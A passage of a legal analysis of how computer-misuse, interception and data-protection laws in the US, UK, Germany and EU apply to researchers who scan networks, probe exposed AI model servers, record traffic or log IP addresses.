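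European Union law sets a minimum that resembles the German rule. *Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) requires member states to criminalize intentional access without right "where committed by infringing a security measure", at least in cases that are not minor. According to its preamble, breaking a website's terms of service should not by itself lead to criminal liability. Member states may still punish more than the directive requires, so someone who scans computers can't assume that every EU country follows the German rule.

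By autumn 2026, none of the three countries had given scanners a statutory defence. The CFAA text on govinfo shows no amendment after October 2020. As of 10 September 2026, the official text of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* contained no defence for research, although the government had proposed one. In Germany, the justice ministry's 2024 draft would have exempted people who look for a security flaw in order to report it to those responsible, but it never became law. The current coalition has promised legal certainty for security researchers, but in late August 2026 Rudl described that promise as still a nebulous declaration of intent.

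### What American courts have decided

Congress did not define "without authorization", so judges have had to work out what it means. *Moulton v. VC3*, a 2000 federal trial court decision, is the best-known American ruling on a port scan. Scott Moulton, a contractor who looked after a Georgia county's emergency-call system, scanned a connected network and reached a server belonging to VC3, a rival contractor. Police arrested him, and VC3 later brought a CFAA claim against him. The court rejected the claim because the scan had not given Moulton access to VC3's network or impaired anything on it, and the time VC3's staff spent investigating did not count as damage.

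The part about staff time now matters much less, because in 2001 Congress defined "loss" to include the reasonable cost of responding to an offence and assessing the harm. A company can now count that cost towards the $5,000 it needs to sue, and a few days of an outside security firm's time would probably be enough. The company must still prove that the scanner broke the Act, so the finding that a port scan is not access remains useful, although other courts are free to disagree with it.

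*United States v. Auernheimer* concerned data that AT&T had unintentionally exposed on a public website. In 2010, the company's servers returned an iPad owner's email address to anyone who sent the device's identification number. Daniel Spitler wrote a script that guessed the numbers and collected about 114,000 addresses, and Andrew Auernheimer helped pass them to the news site Gawker. A jury convicted Auernheimer in 2012 of conspiring to violate the CFAA, and the judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison. In Rapid7's *Legal Considerations for Widespread Scanning*, a lawyer on Auernheimer's defence team warned others who run scans that a court had found a violation even though nobody had breached a technical barrier.

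A federal appeals court threw out the conviction in April 2014, but only because prosecutors had brought the case in New Jersey, where neither the men nor the servers had been. The judges noted in a footnote that the trial had produced no evidence of the script breaching a password or other barrier in the code. This suggested their view but did not settle whether the access was a crime. By then Auernheimer had spent about a year in prison.

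The Supreme Court first interpreted the CFAA's access rules in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. The Court ruled six to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database and his corrupt motive did not change that. It described the test as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a person either may or may not enter a particular part of a system. It declined to decide whether a contract or written policy can close a gate, or only a technical barrier. Because the Court treated motive as irrelevant to authorisation, a researcher's good intentions probably would not excuse access that nobody permitted.

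In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied this reasoning to the public web. hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles to sell predictions about which employees might leave their jobs. LinkedIn sent a letter telling hiQ to stop and used technical measures to block it, and hiQ sued to keep its access. The court upheld a preliminary order in hiQ's favour, reasoning that access can be "without authorization" only where a site normally requires permission, for example by asking for a login.

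That ruling was provisional, and courts elsewhere in the country do not have to follow it. The trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and in December 2022 hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it. Still, the ruling's reasoning suggests that a website owner who objects to a scan cannot make a public page private just by sending a letter. An objection would matter more in the UK, because section 1 depends on consent, and a scanner who received the objection can hardly claim not to know that the owner had refused consent.

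### The Justice Department's promise not to prosecute

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline CFAA charges against people who did, and intended to do, good-faith security research. The policy defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The researcher must work in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use the findings mainly to make that class of device or service safer, or to protect its users. Someone who looks for flaws to extort money from the owners does not qualify. The same policy tells prosecutors not to charge people merely for breaking a website's terms of service, such as by embellishing a dating profile.

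The policy is an instruction to the department's own lawyers. Defendants cannot rely on it in court, and a future attorney general could withdraw it without asking Congress. State prosecutors can ignore it, and most states have their own computer-crime laws. Private companies suing under the CFAA and prosecutors in other countries can ignore it too.

The policy's definition of research is also narrow. A scan for servers that lack a password fits easily, since a missing password is a security flaw. An outsider who probes a company's machines to learn whether it is hiding an AI incident may not be looking for a security flaw. A defence lawyer would no doubt point out that the policy covers work promoting "security or safety", but access must still be solely for the purpose of dealing with a flaw. The outsider would therefore depend more on a prosecutor's sympathy than on the policy's wording.

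### Five ways to probe an AI server

One example is Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own computer. It doesn't ask for a password, and by default it accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. Changing one setting opens it to the whole internet, and many people have done this, some probably without realising it.

Cisco Talos, a security research group at the networking company, looked for such machines through Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet. In September 2025 it reported more than 1,100 exposed Ollama servers, about a fifth of which had models that a stranger could use. In January 2026 SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys reported far more, about 175,000 hosts in 130 countries, but they had counted every host that appeared during 293 days of scanning, including many online only briefly.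 Nearly half of the hosts were set up to let the model use outside tools, for example to run code.

Suppose a researcher finds one of these machines and goes through five increasingly intrusive steps. The likely answers under each country's main access offence are:

| Step | United States | United Kingdom | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask to connect | Lawful, if *Moulton* is right | Probably lawful, by implied consent | Lawful |
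| Read the banner | Probably lawful | Probably lawful, by implied consent | Lawful |
| Fetch a public page | Lawful on the reasoning in *hiQ* | Lawful if the page is meant for visitors | Lawful |
| Send one prompt to the open model | Probably lawful, but untested | Uncertain, with a real risk | Probably lawful |
| Try a default password | Crime | Crime, even if the password fails | Crime if the password works |

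**Asking to connect** makes the machine run its networking software, so it may well count as "access" under the British definition. The scanner has to rely on implied consent, which is a reasonable argument because machines on the public internet receive these requests all day and can ignore them. In Germany the scanner hardly needs that argument, since it has not overcome any security measure. That might change if it disguised its packets to get past a firewall, which is a security measure.

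Reading a banner yields information, which the CFAA requires for an offence, but the machine sends that information to everyone who connects. Some banners warn that only authorised users may proceed. A scanner can't know about the warning until it arrives, so it cannot reasonably make the first reading a crime. The warning does weaken any claim of implied consent to go further or to connect again later.

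**Fetching a public page** is what every visitor to a website does. The difficult cases involve pages that are public only because nobody has locked them. Auernheimer's associate reached AT&T's records by guessing numbers, and Cuthbert tried an address that the website's designers never meant anyone to use. Under the reasoning in *hiQ*, neither would have bypassed an access control, and German prosecutors took much the same view of the CDU's app. A British court would ask whether the owner had consented to that kind of access, and the need to guess an address suggests that the owner had not.

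**Sending a prompt** to an open model is the step on which the three countries differ most. Cisco Talos asked servers a trivial arithmetic question to test whether they would answer strangers. The best argument for this test is that it reveals nothing private, uses very little of the owner's electricity, and shows whether the server is really open or only appears to be. But it also makes someone else's machine work for the researcher. If the model is not already in memory, the machine may have to load several gigabytes and slow down its other tasks.

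In Germany a prompt probably does not break section 202a, because there is no security to overcome. The lack of a password also helps the researcher in the United States, although *hiQ* involved profiles that LinkedIn deliberately showed to the public, and a judge might see a misconfigured private server differently. In the UK a prompt may be an offence, because the model is a program, the prompt causes it to run, and the owner has probably not agreed to strangers using it. The researcher's best defence is that they did not know the access was unauthorised, since some owners open their servers on purpose. But researchers tend to undermine this defence in their reports. Cisco Talos described the servers it found as susceptible to "unauthorized access", and if a British researcher wrote that about a server after prompting it, prosecutors could use the statement as evidence.

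A less intrusive probe is often enough. Ollama will list the models installed on a machine on request, without running any of them. SentinelLABS and Censys learned a lot from these lists, including which hosts offered models with their safety instructions removed. Asking for the list still counts as access in the UK, but it uses almost no computing power and is much more like reading a banner. Ollama will also accept instructions to download or delete models. Deleting one would be damage or interference under all three countries' laws, even if the researcher only wanted to see whether it would work.

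Trying a default password is the clearest case. A login page shows that access requires permission, and entering "admin" as both username and password is an attempt to get in without it. *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues* (Maass, Pridöhl et al., 2021) warns that German criminal law forbids this, citing a German prosecutor who specialises in cybercrime. The makers of the Carna botnet did it hundreds of thousands of times. If the password fails, American law can punish the attempt and British law treats the offence as already complete, but section 202a of the German Criminal Code does not cover attempts. Researchers who want to know how many devices still have default passwords will have to estimate the number another way.

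### How often scanners end up in court

Very few scanners end up in court. Besides *Moulton*, the best-known cases over plain port scans come from Finland and Israel. In 2003, Finland's Supreme Court found a teenager who had scanned a bank's network guilty of attempted computer intrusion and ordered compensation for the bank. But in 2004, an Israeli judge acquitted a man who had scanned the website of Mossad, the country's foreign intelligence service.

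Germany has the most useful figures, although they concern security research in general. Police recorded 13,206 cases of data spying, interception and related offences in 2022, yet courts convicted only 43 people under section 202a and five under section 202b. Many of the other cases presumably involved criminals whom nobody could identify. The official statistics don't show how many cases involved researchers, but the Federal Ministry of Justice knew of fewer than ten from press reports.

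The law can change how researchers behave even when there are few cases. Petersen and colleagues report that German researchers avoid telling companies about flaws directly and instead go through the federal cybersecurity office or the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association that relies partly on volunteers. Both now receive more reports than they can comfortably handle. Some researchers have reported themselves to the police. Those who drop a project don't appear in any statistics.

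The numbers may also be a poor guide for anyone investigating a powerful organisation. Few owners who notice a scan care enough to call a lawyer. This matters in Germany, where prosecution under section 202a depends on a complaint unless prosecutors find a special public interest, according to the Council of Europe's *Status regarding Budapest Convention*. But a company that is concealing an AI incident watches its network closely, has lawyers on hand, and would benefit if the police treated its investigator as a suspect. Wittmann faced a complaint even though the CDU had no such secret to keep from the police.

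### Several countries' laws at once

Computer-misuse laws apply across borders. The British offence applies if either the person or the target computer is in the UK. A British citizen abroad can also commit it without involving a computer in the UK, if the act is a crime in the country where it happens. EU member states must claim jurisdiction over offences committed from their territory or against a system located there. The CFAA's definition of a protected computer includes machines outside the United States if their use affects American commerce or communication.

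A researcher in Berlin might rent a server in Virginia and use it to send a prompt to an open AI model in Manchester. German law applies because the researcher is in Germany, and it probably permits the prompt. British law applies because the model is in England, and it may prohibit the prompt. American prosecutors could also take an interest because the request left from Virginia. Extradition treaties generally require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, so Germany would be unlikely to hand the researcher over. But the researcher could risk arrest by travelling to Britain, for example to attend a conference in London.

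No research group running an internet-wide scan can get legal advice on every country's laws. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, an international treaty, has made those laws more similar, but Maass and colleagues point out that countries have implemented it differently. They also warn that researchers usually can't pass criminal responsibility on to their universities.

Most careful scanners only connect, read banners and fetch public pages, which is probably lawful almost everywhere. A team that needs to go further could send prompts only to machines in countries where a lawyer has approved the method. But the databases that match IP addresses to countries contain errors, so some of those machines will be in other countries.

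## When does recording traffic count as wiretapping?

American law protects what people say online more strongly than whom they contact, and it applies different rules to data that a provider has stored. The European Union protects both content and metadata on public networks. The main British interception offence covers only content and exempts whoever controls a private network. Recording packets sent to one's own machines is therefore fairly safe legally in all three places, but tapping other people's conversations as an outsider rarely is.

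### Three American statutes

The Wiretap Act covers content in transit. It bans interception and also makes it a crime to use or disclose content that a person knows, or has reason to know, was illegally intercepted by someone else. An observer who accepts a leaked packet capture could break this rule by using or disclosing its contents, even without having recorded anything. The First Amendment limits the rule. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call about a matter of public concern, because the host had played no part in the recording.

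The pen-register law, sections 3121 to 3127 of the federal criminal code, covers addressing data in transit. A pen register records where outgoing communications go, and a trap and trace device records where incoming ones come from. Congress wrote the law for telephones in 1986 and in 2001 extended it to any "device or process" that records routing or addressing information, which includes software. Nobody may use either kind of device without a court order unless an exception applies, and only police and government lawyers can apply for one. A violation is a misdemeanour that carries up to a year in prison. Unlike the Wiretap Act, the law doesn't give victims a right to sue.

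The Stored Communications Act applies once a provider holds the data. Section 2702 limits what companies that offer communications services to the public may voluntarily hand over. The lawyer Aaron Burstein writes in *Conducting Cybersecurity Research Legally and Ethically* that the Act has little effect on what a provider does with the data internally. A university may therefore find it easier to study its own stored logs than to share them with another university.

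The legal line between content and addressing data differs from the technical line between payload and header. An email's To and From lines travel in the payload, but courts treat them as addressing data, while lawyers commonly regard the subject line as content. Web addresses are harder to classify because the address of a search results page often includes the user's search terms. An archived U.S. Department of Justice manual notes that courts have raised this problem and tells prosecutors to consult the department's computer-crime lawyers about it.

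American communications statutes have no research exception, unlike medical-privacy law, which gives researchers ways to obtain health records without patients' consent. Researchers who record traffic currently have to rely on exceptions that Congress wrote for others. Burstein reports that Sicker and colleagues thought these statutes too vague to show whether a given recording was lawful, but doubted that new legislation would make them much clearer.

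### The provider and consent exceptions

A network engineer who captures packets to trace a break-in easily fits the Wiretap Act's provider exception. A professor on the same campus who copies the same packets to study how people use video calls probably does not, because the capture isn't necessary to run the service or protect the university's property. The professor's best chance of qualifying is to work with the security staff on a project that helps defend the network. Burstein warns that showing that the project is legal may not be enough to persuade them, since the university must also consider how students and staff would react.

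The pen-register law has a wider exception, which easily covers routine flow records. The U.S. Code's *General prohibition on pen register and trap and trace device use; exception* lets a provider record addressing data to operate, maintain and test its service, or to protect its users from abuse.

Consent is simple when the observer is one of the parties, but much harder to establish on a shared network. Federal law requires only one party's consent, so if a student agrees to monitoring, it is also lawful to record the emails that outsiders send to that student. Some states, including California, require everyone's consent. Universities often say in their terms of use that they monitor the network, but Burstein thinks it is unclear whether such notices cover large-scale recording for research. Holderman (2012), a federal judge in Illinois, similarly would not assume in *In re Innovatio IP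 Ventures, LLC Patent Litigation* that privacy waivers on public Wi-Fi allowed an unrelated company to record customers' traffic.

Another exception covers the communications of a "computer trespasser", meaning someone who has broken into a machine. It would help security researchers, but the U.S. Code limits it to people acting under government authority in a lawful investigation, with permission from the machine's owner or operator.

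### Google's Street View cars and open Wi-Fi

The remaining exception covers communications "readily accessible to the general public". It looks most promising for outsiders because it requires neither a role in the network nor anyone's consent. In *Joffe v. Google*, the court considered whether it includes unencrypted Wi-Fi.

Between 2007 and 2010, the cars that photographed streets for Google's maps also carried Wi-Fi antennas. Google wanted the names and hardware addresses of nearby networks, which help phones work out where they are. But the cars also stored fragments of unencrypted traffic from those networks, including emails, passwords and documents. They collected about 600 gigabytes in more than 30 countries. Google apologised in May 2010 and was sued by people whose networks the cars had passed.

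Under the Wiretap Act, a "radio communication" counts as readily accessible if it is not scrambled or encrypted and is not in a few other protected groups. Google argued that anyone may record unencrypted Wi-Fi because it uses radio waves. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in 2013. Its amended opinion, reprinted in Google's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2014), gives "radio communication" what the judges considered its everyday meaning, a mainly auditory broadcast such as AM radio or a walkie-talkie conversation. The judges worried that under Google's reading, someone who emailed a sensitive document from a secure network would lose the law's protection if the doctor or lawyer receiving it had left their Wi-Fi open.

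The ruling said Google could not use the special definition, but it did not decide whether open Wi-Fi is readily accessible in the ordinary sense of the words. The court's first opinion, in September 2013, had said it was not, because Wi-Fi signals do not travel far and most people lack the expertise to decode them, according to the privacy group EPIC. Google asked for a rehearing, and in December the judges deleted that part of the opinion. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2014, and Google later settled for $13 million.

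Judge Holderman had already reached the opposite conclusion. Innovatio, which owned Wi-Fi patents, wanted evidence that hotels and coffee shops were infringing them, so its technicians took a laptop into those businesses and recorded packets. Their adapter cost $698, a basic one cost $198, and the analysis software was free. Because anybody could buy the equipment, Holderman held that traffic on unencrypted public Wi-Fi was readily accessible, even though most customers didn't know it was. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it didn't cover the businesses' private networks.

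Innovatio had also changed its software to overwrite each payload and keep only the header. It argued that a communication is not intercepted until it reaches permanent storage. Holderman hesitated to accept this, because the Act contains no such requirement and because people may censor themselves if they know a stranger can acquire their messages even briefly. He did not have to decide the point, so discarding payloads immediately after capture remains risky.

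Read literally, federal law might allow a stranger in a café to record everyone's unencrypted traffic in full, yet make it a crime to record only the addresses. The exception for readily accessible communications applies to the Wiretap Act and the Stored Communications Act, but not to the pen-register law. By definition, pen registers do not collect content, so a device that records everything may not be one. The defendants in *Innovatio* raised the pen-register law in a single paragraph. Judge Holderman answered that every Wi-Fi device has to read the addresses on nearby packets to find its own, so their argument would make ordinary users criminals. He declined to apply the law without fuller argument.

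Network defenders have reason to want a clearer rule. Google pointed out in its petition that companies listen for unauthorised Wi-Fi access points on their premises, and that their equipment also picks up neighbours' open networks. A person whose communications were unlawfully intercepted can claim statutory damages of $10,000 or $100 for each day of the violation, whichever is greater.

### What a provider may give a researcher but not the police

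An outsider who cannot record traffic may be able to get records from a company that already has them. Under the U.S. Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* (2010), a provider that serves the public may not disclose the stored contents of communications to anyone unless an exception applies, such as consent from the sender or recipient. Section 2702(c)(6) lets the provider give other customer records to anyone who is not a "governmental entity", but it may give them to a government body only with consent, legal process or another exception, such as the one for emergencies.

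An internet provider could therefore give flow records to a private researcher investigating a concealed AI incident but have to refuse them to a police officer without a court order. Burstein explains that Congress mainly wanted to protect people from government surveillance and left private analysis largely unregulated.

Companies do share records this way. In 2021 the news site Motherboard reported that internet providers were giving flow records to Team Cymru, a security company, in return for information about threats. In 2022 it reported that American military agencies had bought access to Team Cymru's data. The rule Congress wrote to keep records from the government did little to stop the government from getting them through another company.

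Section 2702(c)(6) is of limited use to independent observers because it permits disclosure but does not require it, and a provider with something to hide will refuse. It also covers only stored records, not the contents of communications. If a researcher asks the provider to start recording live traffic for a study, the Wiretap Act and pen-register law apply again.

The researcher's employer also matters, because "governmental entity" includes state agencies and Burstein thinks the term could extend to public universities. A provider might then be allowed to give records to a professor at Stanford, which is private, but not to one at Berkeley. Publishing the records creates a similar problem because government employees can read a public website. The provider could argue that it had not "knowingly" disclosed anything to the government, but Burstein doubts that researchers or their institutions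 would want to rely on this argument.

Other laws may forbid what section 2702 allows. A separate federal statute generally requires cable companies, which supply much of America's home broadband, to get a subscriber's consent before disclosing personally identifiable information. A provider may also have promised its customers privacy, and European data-protection law may apply to some of the records. Section 2702 does not apply to a business that provides internet access only to its own staff, because that is not a service to the public. It may cover a university's open guest Wi-Fi but perhaps not its network for students and staff.

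### European and British rules

Article 5 of the EU's ePrivacy Directive (2002) requires member states to protect the confidentiality of communications "and the related traffic data" (roughly, metadata) on public networks and publicly available services. They must prohibit anyone other than the users from listening to, tapping, storing or otherwise intercepting either, unless the users concerned consent or the law authorises it. Unlike American law, the article does not distinguish between content and addressing data, so somebody who records only headers on a public network in the EU needs much the same justification as somebody who records whole conversations.

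The directive has no research exception. It allows the technical storage needed to carry a message, and lets member states make exceptions for purposes such as national security, criminal investigations and dealing with unauthorised use of a network. The EU's highest court has relied on the same article when limiting laws that make providers keep everyone's traffic records.

A directive binds governments, so an observer's penalty depends on national law. Under section 202b of the German criminal code, for example, intercepting data from a non-public transmission can bring up to two years in prison. Article 5 applies only to public networks and services, so it may not cover a company's closed internal network. Data-protection law would still apply to any personal data in the recording.

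The UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 distinguishes between content and metadata. Under section 3, it is an offence to intentionally intercept a communication during its transmission, without lawful authority, if the interception takes place in the UK. The maximum sentence is two years. Interception means making content available to someone other than the sender or intended recipient, and content means anything that reveals something of the communication's meaning. So recording ordinary packet headers is not an offence under section 3. A separate offence of unlawfully obtaining communications data applies only to people working for public authorities.

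British network engineers were already making this distinction under the previous law. *Network Monitoring & Measurement* (Cormack, 2005), a talk by a security adviser to the UK's academic network, separated passive monitoring, which looks at the headers of other people's traffic, from interception, which can reveal the content.

The 2016 Act makes a large exception for private networks. A person who has the right to control such a network, or who has that person's consent, commits no crime by intercepting communications on it. The sender or recipient can still sue if the interception had no lawful authority. Regulations made in 2018 provide that authority for some business purposes, including detecting unauthorised use, if the business has made reasonable efforts to tell users. An outsider without official authorisation needs the consent of both the sender and the recipient, whereas in the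 United States one party's consent can be enough.

In Britain, the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006 makes it a separate offence to use radio equipment without authority to learn the contents, sender or addressee of a message meant for somebody else. A stranger who collects only addresses might therefore commit no interception offence on a cable but break the law by doing the same over Wi-Fi.

### Four observers

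The likely answers for four common situations are:

| Observer | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telescope owner | Probably lawful, as the recipient | Probably outside Article 5; data protection applies | Probably not interception |
| Honeypot owner | Probably lawful for traffic sent to the decoy; risky if the decoy relays other people's | Much the same | Much the same |
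| University capturing its campus link | Lawful for security; doubtful for general research without consent | Depends on whether the network is public; metadata has protection too | No interception offence if the university permits it, though users might sue |
| Stranger on a shared link | Felony for content, unless the open Wi-Fi exception applies; addresses alone are unsettled | Generally unlawful, even for metadata | Crime for content, and for addresses too if taken by radio |

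**A telescope owner** can usually claim to be a party to the communication, because the packets were sent to its addresses. The claim is weaker for packets that arrive by mistake, such as when someone mistypes an address, because the sender meant them for another machine. A telescope that never replies receives few such messages in full, because most connections have to be accepted before the sender transmits any content. One that replies will collect more. The pen-register law could in theory apply to a log of senders' addresses, but it has an exception where the user of the service consents, and the telescope's owner is a user of its own internet connection. Much the same reasoning allows people to have caller ID.

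A honeypot owner might try to rely on the provider exception, but *Security Monitoring of the Cyber Space* (2016) notes that the law does not yet include honeypots in it. The survey suggests displaying a banner that makes consent to monitoring a condition of access, but an intruder who comes in through a software flaw may never see it. Burstein describes earlier legal work by Salgado, who concluded that the best way for researchers to reduce the risk was to place decoys within real working networks, where the owner has something to protect.

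The party exception seems stronger, because the intruder sends commands directly to the decoy. It stops helping if the intruder then uses the decoy to pass traffic between other people. The researcher in Amin and colleagues' interviews who had this problem threw the data away, which was probably also the safest legal choice if judged under United States law. A honeypot owner can reduce the risk by blocking or tightly limiting the decoy's outbound connections.

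**A university capturing its campus link** has the most useful recording of the four and must answer to the most people. It may hold packets for security and want to reuse them for research. Federal law restricts that later use much less than the original recording, provided the recording was lawful and the data stay within the university, so researchers have a reason to ask for data the security team already has before proposing a new capture. Burstein adds that they should be frank with the university about when a person, not just a program, might read somebody's messages.

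**A stranger on a shared link** has no network to protect and is not a party to the communications. Someone on the network might consent, but that would cover recording only that person's traffic. On a wired connection in the United States, no ordinary exception is likely to cover the rest. On open Wi-Fi, *Innovatio* supports the practice and *Joffe* does not quite rule it out, but together they offer weak protection against a felony charge.

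### California's suits over IP addresses

Federal prosecutors have shown little interest in people who log IP addresses, but private lawyers in California have sued over it. California's own pen-register provision, section 638.51 of the penal code, is part of the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA). Unlike the federal law, CIPA has let individuals sue, and damages can be $5,000 per violation. Plaintiffs have used it against companies whose websites contain trackers, small programs that send visitors' IP addresses to advertising and analytics firms. *California lawmakers pass SB 690, cutting CIPA tracking lawsuits* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the number of filings rose from about 600 in February 2025 to nearly 4,000 by September 2026.

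Judges have disagreed about whether a tracker is a pen register. In *Shah v. Fandom, Inc* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss a claim that gamespot.com had caused browsers to download trackers that recorded users' IP addresses and sent them to third parties. In September 2024, a California state court ruled the opposite way in *Casillas v. Transitions Optical*. Inside Class Actions' *Court Holds CIPA's Pen Register Provision Does Not Impose Liability* (2024) explains that no website can load without receiving the visitor's IP address, and that the state court held the legislature had not made this basic process a crime.

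Durham (2026), in *Uncertainty Continues in California on CIPA Section 638.51 Claims*, found that by February 2026 federal trial judges mostly agreed in treating trackers as pen registers, while many state judges read the law more narrowly. In May, a Los Angeles judge dismissed a case against NetScout, a network monitoring company, over software on its website, ruling that the provision concerned telephone communications. In August, a state appeals court issued a tentative ruling in a case against Variety Media. According to Captain Compliance's *Variety Media CIPA Ruling* (2026), the court thought that the law may apply to the internet but that collecting IP addresses may not be enough to violate it.

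The legislature then passed Senate Bill 690, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. It ends private pen-register suits over conduct on websites and apps. WilmerHale (2026) says in *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* that the change applies retroactively to the two years before the law takes effect. Rijo (2026) reports in *Newsom bans one kind of private web tracking lawsuit* that from 2027 only the state's attorney general will be able to bring these claims. Small businesses had complained of abusive suits, but Ortiz (2026) argues in *How Silicon Valley used Main Street's outrage against California privacy law* that the reform also quietly protects the largest technology companies.

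It may do less for internet researchers. A network telescope or a packet capture on a cable is neither a website nor an app, so on a plain reading a private person could still sue over one. The suit would be weak against a telescope owner, who only logs the senders of unsolicited packets. It would be stronger against someone who records addresses on a link that other people use, which is much closer to what a traditional pen register does. California also still has a separate rule that requires every party's consent to record content.

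### What encryption changes

Most web traffic is now encrypted, so an observer on a link typically sees only metadata and often the website's name, which many connections still send unencrypted at the start. In the United States, this makes the pen-register law more important and the Wiretap Act less so. The website's name is hard to classify because it helps direct the connection, like an address, but may also reveal what the visit is about, as with the name of an abortion clinic or a whistleblowing service.

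The law is unsettled on whether recording an encrypted payload counts as acquiring its contents. An observer without the key cannot read the message, which is a good argument that no interception occurred. But some courts have treated an interception as complete once someone captures the communication, even if nobody listens to it, and a person who keeps the recording might obtain the key later. The cautious course is to configure the equipment never to collect payloads.

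Encryption also makes it hard for a stranger to argue that traffic was readily accessible to the public, if a password and encryption protect the Wi-Fi network. A university or employer that installs software to decrypt its users' connections, as some do for security, is again acquiring content and needs an exception that permits it.

Encryption doesn't stop either end of a connection from reading the traffic, because each has to decrypt it to use it. A honeypot owner can read an intruder's encrypted commands, while the internet provider carrying them sees only that two machines are in contact. Encryption therefore makes it more useful to be a party to the connection, and American and British law also treat parties most generously. Encryption gives much less legal help to an observer in the middle of an EU public network, because Article 5 protects traffic data even when nobody can read the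 message.

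## Is an IP address personal data, and what follows for an observer?

In the European Union, an IP address is personal data for anyone who has a realistic and lawful way to find out who was using it. Observers who record other people's addresses should assume that some of those addresses are personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, then applies even if the observer doesn't know any names. The GDPR allows internet measurement, but the observer needs a recognised legal ground for holding the data, usually has to explain the work publicly, and must protect the people behind the addresses. Britain kept a near-copy of the law after leaving the EU, while the United States has no general federal equivalent.

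### Breyer and the route to a name

Patrick Breyer, a German privacy campaigner, sued the German government because most of its public websites logged every visit. Each entry included the page requested, any search terms, the time and the visitor's IP address. The government said it needed the logs to stop attacks and prosecute the attackers. Breyer's address was "dynamic", meaning his internet provider assigned a new one for each connection, and only the provider could say who had held it at a given moment.

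German lawyers disagreed about whether an IP address held by the government was personal data. Some thought it was enough that anyone could link the address to a person, while others thought the holder had to be able to do so without disproportionate effort. In *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (CJEU, 2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what means the website's operator was reasonably likely to use to identify the person, including help from others. A method does not count if the law forbids it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant.

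German law did not let a provider give a customer's name directly to a website operator. After a cyberattack, however, the operator could go to the authorities, who could get the name from the provider. The Court thought this was enough to make IP addresses personal data for the operator, provided the German courts confirmed that this legal process existed. Its answer also covered the addresses of ordinary visitors, even though the operator could use the process only after an attack.

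The owner of a network telescope is in much the same position, since police can trace an intruder the owner reports. Someone who scans the internet is less able to learn names this way, because the owners of the machines they find have usually done nothing to report. But some owners can be identified directly, for example from a domain name or an encryption certificate that contains a surname.

Many IP addresses, such as those of corporate web servers, don't relate to any individual and usually fall outside the GDPR, which protects living people and not companies. An internet-wide scan collects these along with addresses that do relate to individuals. The scanner has no reliable way to separate them, so it is safer to treat the whole list as personal data.

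### SRB and who holds the key

The same record can be personal data for one holder and not for another. The Court confirmed this in *EDPS v SRB* (CJEU, 2025), a case about a failed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It pseudonymised some of the comments, replacing names with codes, and sent them to the accounting firm Deloitte. Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their data.

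The Court held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. The comments might not be personal data for Deloitte if it had no way to work out who had written them. Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) points out that withholding the key may not be enough, because the recipient must also be unable to identify people by cross-checking other information. The SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte, because the Court judged that duty from the SRB's position when it collected the comments, and at that time the SRB knew who everyone was.

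This ruling could help outside researchers. If an internet provider replaced its customers' addresses with codes before giving flow records to a university, the university might hold no personal data, but the provider's own duties would not change. However, cross-checking is hard to rule out with network traffic. A researcher who runs a website could match visits to it with the provider's records by time and size, and learn which code stands for which address.

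In October 2022 a website operator received a letter demanding €170 because the site used Google Fonts, which had made a visitor's browser send its IP address to Google in the United States. According to PPC Land's *German court asks EU to clarify IP address data protection rules*, one of the people being sued over the demand had used a crawler programmed to find such sites. The dispute led Germany's Federal Court of Justice to ask the CJEU in *VI ZR 258/24* (Bundesgerichtshof, 2025) whether an IP address sent this way is personal data if the recipient cannot reasonably identify the visitor.

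### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, called the Digital Omnibus, that would change the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would be personal for an organisation only if that organisation had means it was reasonably likely to use to identify the person. It would not be personal for that organisation merely because someone else, such as a later recipient of the data, could identify the person.

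Supporters say this only writes down what the courts have already decided. IAPP's *EU Digital Omnibus*, published by an association of privacy professionals, finds nothing new in the wording and traces it to the Court's rulings and the GDPR's preamble. Foley's *EU Digital Omnibus Regulation impact on the GDPR's Definition of Personal Data*, published by a law firm, likewise welcomes the clarification that data are not personal just because someone somewhere could identify the individual.

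In EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged lawmakers to reject the change, saying that it went beyond the Court's rulings and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. Their best argument is against the part about later recipients, because the Court said in a 2023 case about vehicle identification numbers that data can be indirectly personal for a company that supplies them to somebody able to identify the owner.

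That difference would matter to a telescope owner who publishes a list of addresses. Internet providers can read the list and look up their own customers, so under the 2023 ruling it may be personal data for the owner as well. Under the Commission's wording, the providers' ability to do this would not be enough to make the list personal data for the owner. But the wording probably wouldn't exempt the owner from the GDPR altogether, because in *Breyer* the website's operator could itself use the route through the police.

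Other critics doubt that the test would work in practice. Stalla-Bourdillon, in *Deja vu in data protection*, argues that the wording is open to highly problematic interpretations and largely disregards what statisticians know about preventing re-identification. Ted, on the blog *Ted is writing things*, notes that an organisation would have to consider everything else it holds, and that its answer could change after a merger or a new product. He also expects companies to call more of their data anonymous so they can keep and reuse it. In *Ranking*, the Austrian privacy campaign group noyb says the original plan would have put even online advertising beyond the GDPR's reach.

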